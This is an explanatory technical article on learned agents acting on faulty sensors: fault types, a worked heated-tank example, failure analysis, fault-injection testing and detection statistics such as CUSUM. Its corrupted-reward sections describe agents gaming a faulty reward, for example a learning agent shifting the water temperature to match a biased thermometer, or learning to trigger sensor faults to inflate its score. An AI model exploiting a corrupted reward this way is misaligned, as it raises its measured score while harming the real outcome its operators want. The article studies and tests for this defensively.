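# Learned agents acting on faulty sensors: detection, safe modes and corrupted reward

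## Agents, sensors and the kinds of sensor fault

A learned agent is a system that chooses actions to achieve a goal, using a rule it learned in training rather than one an engineer wrote. Robot arms, driving software and plant controllers can all work this way. These agents depend on sensors, which can fail when a wire comes loose, calibration drifts, or a camera keeps sending the same picture. Balaban, Saxena and colleagues wrote in *Modeling, Detection, and Disambiguation of Sensor Faults for Aerospace Applications* (2009) that sensors had gained a reputation as the "weak link" as the systems around them grew more reliable, and blamed sensor failures for an aborted space shuttle take-off. Learned agents add two complications. Because no engineer wrote the agent's rule, engineers can't simply read it to predict how the agent will respond to sensor readings unlike those in its training.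 And if the agent is still learning, the faulty sensor may also supply the score it learns from.

Balaban and colleagues define a sensor fault as an unexpected deviation in a sensor's output when nothing is wrong with the system it measures. Engineers also distinguish a fault from a failure. In NASA's *Fault Management Handbook* (2012), a draft guide for spacecraft engineers, a failure is the unacceptable performance of an intended function, and a fault is a cause of failure inside the system. For example, if a thermometer comes away from the wall of a water tank and the water is kept at the wrong temperature as a result, the detachment is the fault and the wrong temperature is the failure.

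### The loop of observation, action and reward

At any moment the world is in some state, such as the actual temperature of the water. The agent receives only an observation, which is whatever the sensors report, and responds with an action. The world then moves to a new state, and the agent gets a new observation and a reward, which is a number that measures how well things are going. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. It is usually a neural network, and training adjusts it to collect more reward over time.

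An action can increase reward now but reduce it later, so reward "over time" is usually defined as a weighted sum, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the next reward, r₁ is the one after it, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99 and one step a second, a reward 100 seconds away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls such an agent "myopic".

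Partial observability is the gap between state and observation. In principle, an agent can deal with it by keeping a belief state, which assigns a probability to every possible state of the world given all the observations and actions so far. The agent updates it by Bayes' rule at each step. The belief state holds all the information the best policy needs, but computing it exactly is infeasible in most problems of any size (*Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). *When Sensors Fail* (Vogt-Lowell, Tsiligkaridis and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard agents often choose an action from the current observation alone, which makes them brittle when a sensor drops out. Bayes' rule doesn't fully protect an agent either, because it needs a model of how readings depend on the state, and a fault makes that model wrong.

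### A heated tank

In a small example that makes the effects easy to calculate, an agent has to hold a tank of ten litres of water at 80 °C in a room at 20 °C. Its action is the heater power, from 0 to 1,000 watts. The tank loses 5 watts for every degree it is above room temperature, so holding it at 80 °C takes 300 watts. Three thermometers, A, B and C, each give a reading once a second, with a random error of standard deviation 0.5 °C. At first, the agent's observation and reward both come from thermometer A, and B and C are not used. The reward is minus the absolute difference between the reading and 80 °C, so a reading of 78 °C gives a reward of −2.

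Suppose training has produced a simple policy that supplies 300 watts, plus 20 for every degree the reading is below 80 °C or minus 20 for every degree above. With a working thermometer, this keeps the water close to 80 °C. If the room cools to 10 °C, for example, the water settles at 78 °C.

If thermometer A sticks at 76 °C, the policy adds 80 watts and then holds the power at 380 watts, because heating the water doesn't change the reading. The water ends up at 96 °C. A policy that kept raising the power while the reading stayed low would reach full power and boil the tank.

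If the thermometer sticks at 80 instead, nothing seems wrong. The heater stays at 300 watts and the reward is 0, the highest possible score. When the room cools to 10 °C, the water falls to 70 °C, but the reward is still 0, as it would be even with the heater off. With a working thermometer, random error in the readings brings the average reward to about −0.4 a second even under perfect control, so the agent scores higher with the stuck thermometer.

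### What each fault looks like over time

In the table below, T is the true temperature and e is the ordinary random error, so a healthy reading is T + e. The last column shows how each fault affects the water under the plain policy in a room at 20 °C.

| Fault | Reading while the fault lasts | Example | Effect on the water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck value | a constant, whatever T does | 76 °C | climbs to 96 °C |
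| Constant bias | T + b + e | b = −4 °C | settles at 83.2 °C |
| Slow drift | T + b + e, with b growing | 4 °C lower each year | creeps up to 83.2 °C in a year |
| Extra noise | T + a larger e | standard deviation 3 °C | stays close to 80 °C |
| Spike | T + e + a brief jump | one reading of 130 °C | cools by under 0.01 °C |
| Dropout | nothing, or a filler value | software fills in 0 °C | boils in some 20 minutes |
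| Delay | an old value of T, plus e | more than an hour late | swings without settling |

The first two rows start from the same reading, 76, and end 13 degrees apart. A biased thermometer still responds to heat, so the policy can stop adding power as the reading rises, but a stuck one gives the policy no feedback. Balaban and colleagues also list scaling, which multiplies the true value by some factor. A factor of 0.95 would turn 80 into 76 too, but the error shrinks as the water cools.

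Noise and spikes hardly affect the temperature of this tank, because ten litres of water heat and cool slowly and the errors average out. A robot arm lacks this protection. Both faults still distort the tank's reward. Noise with a standard deviation of 3 °C lowers the average score to about −2.4, even when the water is at exactly 80 °C.

Physical causes of sensor faults tend to affect readings in characteristic ways. A thermocouple measures temperature from the voltage between two joined metals. Balaban and colleagues explain that if its bond to a hot surface decays, the junction becomes cooler than the surface and its readings are biased. Long exposure to heat changes the composition of the metals, which makes the readings drift. Resistance thermometers, which use the rise in a metal's electrical resistance with temperature, can drift by several degrees a year at high temperatures. In the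 tank, a drift of four degrees a year adds about one ten-millionth of a degree per reading and takes about six weeks to equal the standard deviation of the ordinary error.

Fault names are less settled than the table suggests. Balaban and colleagues noted the lack of consensus, and it persists. Their "noise" fault replaces the signal with a random series, whereas Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, add random error to the signal. Windmann and colleagues' "drift" is a constant offset across the whole input window, which most engineers would call a bias. Drift and bias look alike over a short enough window, and *Numerical benchmark for damage identification in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026) treats bias as a possible result of earlier drift. The meaning of "stuck" also varies. In *Tureis* (2026), which covers faults in smart-home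 devices, a stuck sensor's readings don't vary at all, but in Balaban and colleagues' equation they are a constant plus noise, so a check for flat readings would catch only the first kind.

The list of faults by Balaban and colleagues covers only the sensing element, not the electronics that interpret its signal, and it does not include delay. Late readings usually originate after the sensing element. Windmann and colleagues attribute them to communication delays, poor timestamps and unsynchronized clocks.

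### Announced and silent, passing and permanent

*Tureis* separates fail-stop faults, where the sensor shuts down, from faults where it keeps running but produces wrong data. For an agent, it is more useful to separate faults by whether they come with a warning. An announced fault comes with one, such as a flag that marks the reading as invalid, while a silent fault produces plausible readings with no warning.

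The software between sensor and agent often determines which of these faults a dropout becomes. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues set each failed sensor's reading to zero and add a yes-or-no flag for every sensor. They need the flag because they first rescale readings so that zero is the average value. Without it, a dead sensor would look like a healthy one giving an average reading. In the tank, where the average is 80 °C, a dead thermometer would look stuck at 80 °C. Another common practice, which Windmann and colleagues use, is to fill gaps by repeating the last valid value. This turns missing data into a stuck reading.

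Some faults are obvious even though no flag reports them, as when a camera image goes black. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared blacking out one camera with freezing it on a single frame, using π0.5 and GR00T, two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. When the camera overlooking the scene was black from the start of the task, π0.5 completed 28.9% of simulated tasks and GR00T 51.6%. When that camera was frozen, both completed fewer than 10%. On a real robot arm, π0.5 succeeded in nine out of ten trials with the scene camera black and five out of ten with it frozen.

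When the wrist camera froze, the robot's movement commands pointed in almost exactly the same direction as with a working camera for the first 20 steps, about a second. By steps 50 to 79, their direction was practically unrelated to normal. This delay is worrying because anyone watching the commands for signs of trouble would have seen nothing at first. However, once the gripper had closed on an object, the robot dropped it more often with a black wrist camera image than with a frozen one, so a plausible picture is not worse in every respect.

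Faults also differ in how long they last. *A scalable algorithm for identifying multiple sensor faults using disentangled RNNs* (2019) classifies them as permanent, intermittent or transient. A cable that comes off and goes straight back on leaves a single spike. A loose contact can produce the same spike repeatedly at irregular intervals, and Balaban and colleagues rate intermittent faults the hardest to track and diagnose. How long a fault lasts affects the response as well as the diagnosis, since an agent can wait out a two-second gap in the tank's readings but not a thermometer that has failed permanently.

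### Observed and true reward

A sensor fault can corrupt the agent's observations, its reward, or both. In the tank example, a fault in thermometer A corrupts both, because the policy and the reward both depend on its readings. If the reward came from thermometer B instead, a fault in A would make the agent act badly, but the reward would fall, making the problem visible. If only B were faulty, the agent would act on correct readings but learn from an incorrect reward.

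*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives each state s a true reward Ṙ(s), which is the reward a correct measurement would produce, and a corruption function C that turns it into the observed reward, R̂(s) = C(s, Ṙ(s)). Where the sensor works, the two rewards are equal. For example, an agent heating water might lose one point for each degree the water is away from 80 °C. If its thermometer is stuck at 80, C turns every true reward into 0, so water at 70 °C has a true reward of −10 and an observed reward of 0. If the thermometer is stuck at 76, the observed reward is −4 at every temperature, even at 96 °C, where the true reward is −16.

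Most learning methods can cope with a noisy reward, since the errors cancel over many steps. Everitt and colleagues say corruption is harder because the observed reward may also be wrong on average, which more data will not correct. Their example is a house robot that gets the maximum reward by standing in the shower, where water short-circuits its reward sensor. That fault depends on where the robot goes, so a learning robot can get more reward by seeking it out. With the tank's stuck thermometer, every action gets the same reward, so the agent gains nothing by seeking out the fault and can learn nothing from the reward.

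### Fixed policies, learning policies and planners

What a fault does depends heavily on what the agent does with its readings after training ends.

Many agents in service have finished training, and their policy no longer changes. A reward fault cannot alter the behaviour of such an agent, because the policy no longer uses the reward. An observation fault can, even when the sensor provides no useful information. *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* (2023) reports an experiment in which one uninformative sensor on simulated walking robots was made to read either zero or a constant five. Performance fell quickly for policies trained with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, and to a lesser degree for policies from the other training algorithms. Simple controllers that play out a fixed rhythm without sensors were unaffected. Soft actor-critic produced a policy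 highly sensitive to the uninformative sensor unless that sensor's reading was randomised during training.

A policy that is still learning can adapt to a sensor fault, which can help or hurt its performance. *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (2026) reports tests on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, in which a sensor reading shifted as it might after a hard knock to a joint. None of the policies could move with learning switched off, but two recovered close to their original performance when it was on. Recovery was only partial after the complete loss of a sensor.

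This is encouraging, but HalfCheetah's score comes from how far the robot actually runs, which a shifted joint reading cannot falsify. The tank has no score independent of its sensors. If thermometer A has a constant bias of −4 °C, the plain policy holds the water at 83.2 °C. If the agent keeps learning, it will raise the water to 84 °C, so that the reading averages exactly 80 °C. The observed reward then improves from about −0.8 to −0.4 per second, while the true reward drops from −3.2 to −4.

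The remaining case is an agent that plans with a model, predicting the results of possible actions and picking the best one. A planner for the tank could detect a stuck thermometer by comparing its predictions with the readings. After an hour at 380 watts, its model predicts a rise of more than five degrees, while the stuck reading has not changed. However, a planner that starts each new plan from the latest reading ignores this mismatch and orders more heat.

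In experiments from *Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees* (2026), the relation between measurements and the true state drifts while the physics stays the same. A planner continues to miss its target if it relies on its old model of the sensors, but recovers if it updates that model. In simulated driving, the method in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) uses the agent's learned model of its surroundings to identify failed sensors and shut them off while the agent keeps driving.

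## Listing the likely faults and testing an agent against them

The faults described so far can occur in sensors generally, but the builders of a particular agent need a list for their own hardware. The standard way to make one is failure modes and effects analysis. An analyst writes down every way each component could fail and works out how each failure would affect the rest of the system. Engineers then cause the listed sensor faults on purpose, usually in simulation, and record what the agent does.

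### Failure modes and effects analysis

*Integrating Reliability Engineering with Fault Management to Create Resilient Space Systems* (Jones, Fretz and colleagues, 2019) describes the fault analysis for Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere and must operate on its own while out of contact with Earth. For each way a component could fail, the analysts recorded the possible causes, the phase of the mission, and the worst-case effects on the component, its subsystem and the mission. They then assigned a severity from 1 (loss of life or of the spacecraft) to 4 (little or no loss to the mission). They also recorded whether the fault could be observed, from which data, and how soon.

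The team also asked whether the failure could let direct sunlight reach unprotected parts of the spacecraft, a question specific to this mission. For a learned agent, it is also useful to ask how the fault affects the reward. The three rows below are for the heated tank, in a room that varies between 10 and 20 °C. Severity 1 means damage to the tank, 2 means water more than 5 °C from the target, 3 means a smaller lasting error, and 4 means no noticeable effect.

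| Component | Way of failing | Effect on the water | Effect on reward | Severity | Means of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer A | sticks at 80 °C | falls to 70 °C in a cold room | observed 0, true −10 | 2 | readings stop varying; B and C disagree |
| Bond between A and the tank wall | decays, so A reads 4 °C low | settles at 83.2 °C | observed −0.8, true −3.2 | 3 | B and C disagree |
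| Cable to A | comes off, and software fills in 0 °C | boils in some 20 minutes | observed −80, true down to −20 | 1 | reading is impossible for a heated tank |

The observed reward is a poor guide to severity. The loose cable lowers it to −80, but that fault is easy to detect because the thermometer reads 0 °C. The stuck thermometer gives no such sign, and the agent's observed reward is higher with it than with a working one. Jones and colleagues re-sorted their finished table by effect to list the faults that could cause each one. Sorting the tank's table by observed reward would show which faults raise it above its normal level. These faults matter most if the agent is still learning.

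The detection column can also show where a check is missing. The Parker team marked a fault as "passive" if the spacecraft could detect it but had no monitor for it. The decayed bond is passive until someone writes software that compares A with B and C.

The analysis considers one failure at a time, so it misses combinations of failures. The Parker team partly made up for this by asking what each component would do without its expected inputs, such as power. If the tank's three thermometers shared a power supply, the team would find that comparing their readings doesn't help when the supply fails.

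*Effective Fault Management Guidelines* (Hogan, 2009) points out that nobody can prove the list complete. It adds that most spacecraft failures have had common causes, including design and specification errors that this kind of analysis doesn't reveal. It therefore recommends also working from the top down with a fault tree, which starts from an unwanted event and traces its possible causes. If the event is "the water boils", the branches would include a heater switch stuck on, a reading that is far too low, and a target typed in as 180 °C instead of 80. A list of component failures would omit the typing error, because no component has failed. NASA suggests appointing a "gremlin" to think up unusual and perverse ways for the system to fail.

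### Turning the list into random faults

To run tests, engineers also have to decide when each fault starts, how long it lasts and which faults occur together. A simple random model gives each sensor two probabilities per time step: f, the chance that a working sensor fails, and r, the chance that a failed one recovers. This is a two-state Markov chain, meaning the next state depends only on the current one. In the long run, failures and recoveries balance, so if u is the share of time the sensor works, u × f = (1 − u) × r, which gives u = r/(f + r).

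Vogt-Lowell and colleagues add a second layer, because sensors often share a power line or a data connection. Each group of sensors has its own chain, and a sensor delivers a reading only when both it and its group are working. In their experiments, which trained controllers for simulated walking and running robots, the sensors formed three groups with these settings:

| | f | r | Share of time working |
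|---|---|---|---|
| Single sensor | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.90/0.91 ≈ 0.99 |
| Group | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.90/1.45 ≈ 0.62 |

The layers are independent, so a sensor delivers readings about 61% of the time (0.90/0.91 × 0.90/1.45 ≈ 0.61). Vogt-Lowell and colleagues report this share as 60% but call it the "effective recovery rate", which by their own formula is 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81.

The outage lengths that these settings produce are less realistic. A failed group recovers with probability 0.90 at each step, so its average outage lasts 1/0.90, or about 1.1 steps. A group that is down has only a 10% chance of being down at the next step, compared with 38% at a randomly chosen step, even though the paper describes the failures as persistent. Outages would last longer, about 1.6 steps on average, if the simulator drew each step independently with a 38% chance of failure.

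The model allows long outages with other settings. A group with f = 0.0061 and r = 0.01 also works 62% of the time, but each outage lasts 100 steps on average. A walking robot may get through a one-step gap by reusing its last reading, but after 100 steps that reading no longer describes the robot's posture.

Vogt-Lowell and colleagues prove an upper limit on the average reward lost to outages. Each sensor contributes the fraction of time it is down, 1 − u, times the typical size of its reading. The limit is also higher when the policy's actions respond more sharply to readings. It doesn't depend on how long each outage lasts, but longer outages widen the range of losses possible in a single run.

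Every fault in these experiments is flagged. To cover silent faults, a tester could use the same chains to decide when a fault is active, then freeze, bias or delay the reading without flagging it.

### Where to inject a fault

Where engineers inject a fault determines what it can affect. In the tank, a false reading injected at thermometer A reaches everything downstream, including the software that fills gaps, the policy and the reward. If engineers injected it after the gap-filling, the test would miss any harm that step does. Engineers also need to corrupt the reward alone when testing a policy that is still learning, but this test is pointless once learning has stopped.

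Testers should also apply the fault while the agent is running. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested fault detectors on a simulated Moon lander. It applied engine faults and changes in the physics during the flight, but added noise, dropout and delay to recordings of normal flights. Editing recordings takes little work and lets every detector be tested on the same data, but the policy never reacts to the false readings. If a tester edited a recording of the tank so that thermometer A stuck at 76 °C, the water would stay at 80 °C, whereas in a live run the agent would respond to the same fault by heating the water to 96 °C. Edited recordings can therefore show whether a detector notices the first few false readings, but not how the agent would respond to them.

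Some injected faults should come with a false report that nothing is wrong. *BT-Agent* (2026) tests robot agents that carry out tasks by calling ready-made skills. Some of its faults return an error, while others report success for an unfinished job. One makes the robot's press stop short of its target. Each faulty run has a matching run with the same task and settings but no fault, which makes it easier to tell whether the fault caused a difference in the result.

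Testers need to check that the fault they requested actually occurred. In *Alpha*, Joy (2026) had the language model Llama-3 plan the movements of a simulated robot arm and compared it with a scripted planner under the same random seeds. Both succeeded in all 15 runs with delayed observations, at requested delays of about 0.6, 1.0 and 1.5 seconds. But Joy reports that the simulator held only half a second of history when the planner took its observation, so the real delay was always half a second. Joy also reports that the outdated observation placed the block 2.5 cm too high, which was within the gripper's tolerance. The result is therefore best read as 15 tests of one mild fault.

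The scripted planner was still a useful control. In 60 pairs of runs, covering normal conditions, delays, a slipping grip and unreachable targets, it succeeded and failed in exactly the same cases as the language model. Without that comparison, it would have been easy to blame the language model for blocks that slipped out of the gripper.

### What to record

An average over many mild faults can hide a disastrous one, so testers should also report the return (the total reward over a run) under the worst fault on the list. Finding that fault may take a search. *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging* (2025) describes vehicle policies that were trained with random faults and then faced a second agent, which was trained to choose the most disruptive false readings. In one case, this agent made a vehicle perceive another as further forward and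 faster than it was. The policies trained only on random faults did not tolerate the chosen faults well enough. Accidental faults, such as a loose wire, are not timed to do the most harm, so a search like this gives a pessimistic figure. It can still find dangerous combinations of fault and traffic that random sampling would take a long time to hit.

Testers should record the true reward beside the observed reward. This is easy in simulation, because the simulator computes the true water temperature. A real tank needs a separate thermometer that neither the policy nor the reward uses. Without one, a run with thermometer A stuck at 80 °C would look like the best of the test.

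Time to detection is the time from the start of the fault to the first alarm. When a detector misses a fault, Mittag and colleagues record the alarm at the end of the run, so the average delay partly depends on how long the runs are. Reporting the share of missed faults separately avoids this. Mittag and colleagues also run the detectors on fault-free flights, because some detectors' scores rise towards the end of a normal flight, which could be mistaken for detecting a fault.

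How well a detector scores also depends heavily on which faults are tested. For noise, the best detector in *OOD-RL-Bench* ranked a faulty time step above a clean one 99.9% of the time. For delay, the figure was only 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. A test made up of noisy and missing readings would therefore overstate how well a detector works.

### How many runs are enough

If each run draws a fault at random and the agent fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound on the failure rate with 95% confidence. For large n, the bound is about 3/n. After 300 runs without a failure, it is about 1%, and after five it is 45%. Joy ran each fault setting five times per planner and uses a slightly different formula, which gives a range of 56.6% to 100% for the success rate after five successes out of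 five.

The bound holds only for the mixture of faults in the test. If a loose cable occurs in one run out of 100, 300 runs include about three, far too few to judge how the agent handles that fault. Testing eight kinds of fault separately to the 1% standard takes 2,400 runs. Automation can make that many runs practical. For the Cassini spacecraft's entry into orbit around Saturn, NASA reports tens of full system tests, but over 3,000 automated tests of the core attitude-control fault logic.

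Whether a bound of 1% is good enough depends on how often faults occur and how many agents are in service. If each tank has one fault a year, a 1% failure rate means one failure a century for a single tank, but ten a year across 1,000 tanks.

### SensorFault-Bench

Windmann and colleagues built a more standardised test, SensorFault-Bench, for forecasting models rather than agents. The models receive 96 hours of readings and predict the next 6 or 96 hours. The data come from air-quality monitors in Beijing, a wind turbine, an electricity transformer, and road sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area. The benchmark corrupts the input readings in eight ways but leaves the values to be predicted unchanged. The table below gives magnitudes in units of each sensor's standard deviation.

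| Scenario | Strongest version |
|---|---|
| Drift | constant offset of 0.75 |
| Attenuation | readings shrink to a quarter |
| Noise | random error with standard deviation 1 |
| Spike | one jump of 7.5 |
| Time stretch | half the window resampled by a factor of 5 |
| Time compression | half the window resampled by a factor of 0.1 |
| Stuck sensor | last valid value repeated for up to the whole window |
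| Missing data | a gap in all sensors for about half the window |

Each trial uses a severity chosen at random between no effect and the strongest version of the scenario. In every scenario except missing data, a higher severity also affects more sensors, up to half of those eligible. Windmann and colleagues report each model's mean squared error on clean data, its error in its worst scenario, and the ratio of the two. The error in each scenario is an average over all severities, so even the worst-scenario error includes mild cases as well as severe ones.

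Rankings on clean data can disagree with rankings under faults. These are three of the seven models on the transformer data:

| Model | Clean error | Error in worst scenario | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | 0.431 | 0.566 | 1.31 |
| DLinear | 0.438 | 0.548 | 1.25 |
| GRU | 0.664 | 0.707 | 1.06 |

PatchTST, a large neural network, has the lowest error on clean data, but DLinear, a simple linear model, has a lower error than PatchTST under faults. GRU, an older type of network with a memory, loses the least accuracy under faults, but only because it is inaccurate even without them. The gap between PatchTST and DLinear is small, though the same models led on each measure when Windmann and colleagues repeated the training with two more random seeds.

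The worst fault also depends on the task. Stuck or missing readings hurt the forecasts most when the models predicted all seven of the transformer's readings 96 hours ahead, but noise or attenuation hurt them most when the models predicted only the oil temperature from the same inputs. The worst fault for one agent may therefore not be the worst for another that uses the same sensors.

Windmann and colleagues recommend using the benchmark to screen models before testing them against faults recorded from the system where they will be used. The shared severity scale makes datasets comparable, but it doesn't estimate how often or how badly real sensors fail.

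### Faults that these tests miss

SensorFault-Bench applies one fault at a time, and a forecast has no effect on later readings. An agent's actions do affect later readings, so small errors can build up. A forecaster that does well on the benchmark could still lead an agent to choose bad actions.

Testing the agent itself in simulation solves that problem but leaves others. NASA considers it nearly certain that even a moderately complex system has unidentified failure modes. It also warns that simulated hardware often reacts to failures differently from real hardware, and that engineers tend to test a requirement under conditions where they expect the system to meet it.

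For a learning agent, the most serious omission is faults that its own behaviour causes. The proof by Vogt-Lowell and colleagues assumes that outages are independent of the state of the world, and their simulator makes sensors fail regardless of what the robot is doing. That assumption does not hold for the house robot, whose reward sensor short-circuits because it stands in the shower.

A similar fault could occur in the tank. Suppose switching the heater rapidly on and off causes electrical interference that blanks thermometer A, and the software fills in the average reading, 80 °C. The observed reward is then 0 instead of about −0.4, so a learning agent can get more reward by switching the heater rapidly. Blanking the thermometer at random times would not expose this problem, because the agent would get the same occasional bonus whatever it did and would have no reason to change its behaviour.

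To test for such faults, engineers can make the failure probability f depend on the agent's actions and the state of the world. In a simulated tank, f might rise from 0.0001 to 0.1 per step when the heater has switched more than ten times in the past minute. The agent has to keep learning during the test for long enough to encounter the fault and benefit from it. If it then switches the heater more often than an identical agent trained with f independent of switching, it has probably learned to trigger the fault.

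The causes recorded in the failure analysis are a good place to look for links between an agent's actions and sensor faults, since those actions can often produce heat, vibration or rapid switching. The simulator will still contain only the links that somebody thought to include.

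## Detecting that a reading is wrong

A fault detector can fail by missing a fault or raising a false alarm. Making it more sensitive reduces misses but adds false alarms, so a detection time means little without the false-alarm rate.

### Checks on a single sensor

The simplest check is a range check, which rejects physically impossible readings. Water in the heated tank can't be colder than the room or hotter than about 100 °C, so a reading of 0 °C or 130 °C must be wrong.

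Many industrial sensors make this check easier because their transmitters send each measurement as an electric current between 4 and 20 milliamps (mA). If 4 mA stands for 0 °C and 20 mA for 160 °C, a cut wire can't be confused with any temperature on the scale, because it carries no current. NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in process plants, recommends in its guideline NE 43 that transmitters keep measurements between 3.8 and 20.5 mA and signal their own faults with a current below 3.6 or above 21 mA. This reveals some faults that would otherwise be silent, but only if the software passes the warning on instead of, for example, converting every current below 4 mA to 0 °C.

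A rate check rejects a reading that differs too much from the previous one. Warming ten litres of water by 1 °C takes about 41,900 joules, so the 1,000-watt heater can't warm the tank by more than 0.024 °C a second. The limit has to be much looser, because random error alone makes successive readings differ by a standard deviation of 0.7 °C. A limit of 4 °C gives a false alarm about once every two years. It catches a spike to 130 °C but misses a bias of 1 °C.

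A frozen-value check flags readings that have stopped varying. Suppose a thermometer reports once a second, to the nearest 0.1 °C. A healthy one gives five identical readings in a row by chance roughly every 15 hours, but ten in a row only about once in 760 years. Waiting the extra five seconds therefore prevents nearly all false alarms. The check still misses a stuck thermometer whose output is noisy.

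None of these checks would catch a thermometer that reads 4 °C low, because a reading of 76 °C is possible and the readings keep varying. Detecting the error requires an estimate of what the reading should be.

### Comparing a reading with a prediction

The residual is the reading minus its predicted value. For the tank, a prediction can come from the heater power P and the room temperature. If T̂ is the predicted water temperature, then each second

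T̂ₙₑₓₜ = T̂ + [P − 5 × (T̂ − room temperature)] / 41,900

With 300 watts and a room at 20 °C, the predicted temperature settles at 80 °C. If the thermometer reads 81 °C, the residual is 1 °C.

This model doesn't use the thermometer's readings, so a faulty thermometer can't corrupt its predictions. But the model's own errors go uncorrected, and they can be as large as the fault. If the room is 1 °C warmer than the model assumes, the prediction ends up 1 °C too low. If the tank loses 5.1 watts per degree instead of the assumed 5, the prediction ends up 1.2 °C too high.

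A Kalman filter corrects the prediction with the readings. At each step it predicts the temperature and calculates a variance p, which measures how uncertain the prediction is. The residual r should have variance S = p + R, where R is the variance of the sensor's random error (0.25 for the tank's thermometers). The filter then moves its estimate towards the reading by K × r, where K = p/S. The more uncertain the prediction is, the larger K is and the more the filter relies on the reading.

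The correction keeps small modelling errors from building up, but it also moves the estimate towards faulty readings. With K = 0.01, a sudden bias of 1 °C produces a residual of 1 °C at first, about 0.37 °C after 100 seconds and almost nothing after ten minutes. By then the filter's estimate is wrong by nearly the full bias. A Kalman filter with only one thermometer is therefore good at detecting the start of a fault but poor at detecting an existing one.

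### Deciding when a residual is too large

The chi-square test divides the squared residual by its expected variance, q = r²/S. Without a fault, q averages 1 and exceeds 9 0.27% of the time. An alarm when q exceeds 9 is the same as an alarm on any residual more than 3 standard deviations from zero. For several sensors, q = rᵀS⁻¹r, where r is now the list of residuals and S is the matrix of their variances and covariances. The alarm limit then comes from the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom per sensor. For three thermometers, a limit of 14.2 gives the same false-alarm rate.

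Suppose thermometer A starts to read 1 °C high and the prediction is exact. The random error has a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, so the bias is 2 standard deviations. A reading crosses the upper limit if its random error exceeds 1 standard deviation, which has a probability of 15.9%. The test therefore takes 1/0.159 ≈ 6.3 readings on average to detect the bias. When nothing is wrong, it raises a false alarm every 1/0.0027 ≈ 370 readings on average, or about every six minutes, which is too often for an operator to tolerate.

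The problem is that the test forgets. Five readings in a row that are each 2 standard deviations too high are strong evidence of a fault, but none of them crosses the limit. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, adds the evidence up:

g = max(0, g_previous + r/σ − k), with an alarm when g exceeds h

Here σ is the standard deviation of the residual. The allowance k makes the sum fall back towards zero when nothing is wrong. It is usually half the bias that the test should catch, in units of σ, so a bias of 2σ gives k = 1. With that bias, the sum grows by 1 per reading on average, and with h = 5 the test takes about six readings to raise an alarm.

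A standard approximation by the statistician David Siegmund gives the average number of readings before an alarm as

(e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²), where Δ is the bias minus k, and b = h + 1.166

The result is 5.7 with the fault (Δ = 1) and about 113,000 without it (Δ = −1). The table compares this rule with two simpler ones, assuming one reading per second and independent random errors.

| Rule | Average readings to detect a 1 °C bias | Average time between false alarms |
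|---|---|---|
| One reading beyond 3 standard deviations | 6 | 6 minutes |
| Two such readings in a row | 46 | 38 hours |
| CUSUM with k = 1 and h = 5 | 6 | 31 hours |

The second rule is a persistence check, which ignores a signal until it has lasted for some time. It removes most false alarms but takes much longer to detect a bias of this size. CUSUM is as fast as the first rule, with about 300 times fewer false alarms. This version of CUSUM only catches readings that are too high. Adding a second sum for low readings would roughly double the false-alarm rate, to about one every 16 hours.

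CUSUM has to be set for a particular size of fault. With k = 1, CUSUM takes about 940 readings to catch a bias of 0.25 °C, while the 3-standard-deviation rule takes 155. With k = 0.25 and h = 18, CUSUM takes about 69 readings, and false alarms are still about 116,000 readings apart.

In principle, the same settings catch slow drift. A thermometer that drifts upwards by 4 °C a year is 0.125 °C off after 11 days, and by then the test would raise an alarm within about six minutes on average. But the prediction would have to stay accurate to much better than 0.1 °C for those 11 days, because a small error in the room temperature would look exactly like the drift. The model's accuracy therefore usually limits drift detection, and better statistics can't make up for an inaccurate model.

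Because the sum carries over from one reading to the next, a single bad reading can also keep the alarm on after the thermometer has recovered. A reading of 130 °C, which is 100 standard deviations too high, raises the alarm at once and keeps it on for more than a minute and a half afterwards. Engineers can avoid this by capping each residual at, say, 3 standard deviations, so that at least three readings have to contribute to an alarm.

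How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what an alarm triggers. JPL's *Fault Protection* (1995), a guide from the laboratory that runs many of NASA's planetary missions, recommends reasonableness checks, filtering or redundant detections wherever possible. If a bad sensor could raise a false alarm that causes a severe response, such as an irreversible switch of hardware, the guide calls for independent detections that must occur simultaneously. It also advises sending to Earth a "high water mark", the closest each monitor has come to an alarm, so that engineers can see that a limit is too tight before it causes trouble.

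### Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander was lost on 3 December 1999 during its descent to Mars. According to JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), it was probably lost because a brief false signal made its engines shut down too early. The lander sent no data during the descent, so the investigators couldn't rule out other causes, but they had little doubt about this one.

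Each of the three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over, so a signal from any one leg was enough to shut them down. But unfolding the legs, about 1,500 metres up, also tended to trigger the sensors briefly. According to JPL, the average false signal in ground tests lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds.

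The software had a persistence check, which read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and required two positive readings in a row. A false signal of 20 milliseconds or more would always pass, and one between 10 and 20 milliseconds might. A longer check would have rejected more false signals, but only 50 milliseconds were available after a real touchdown. Requiring five readings in a row would have rejected a 33-millisecond signal, but would have used at least 40 of those 50 milliseconds.

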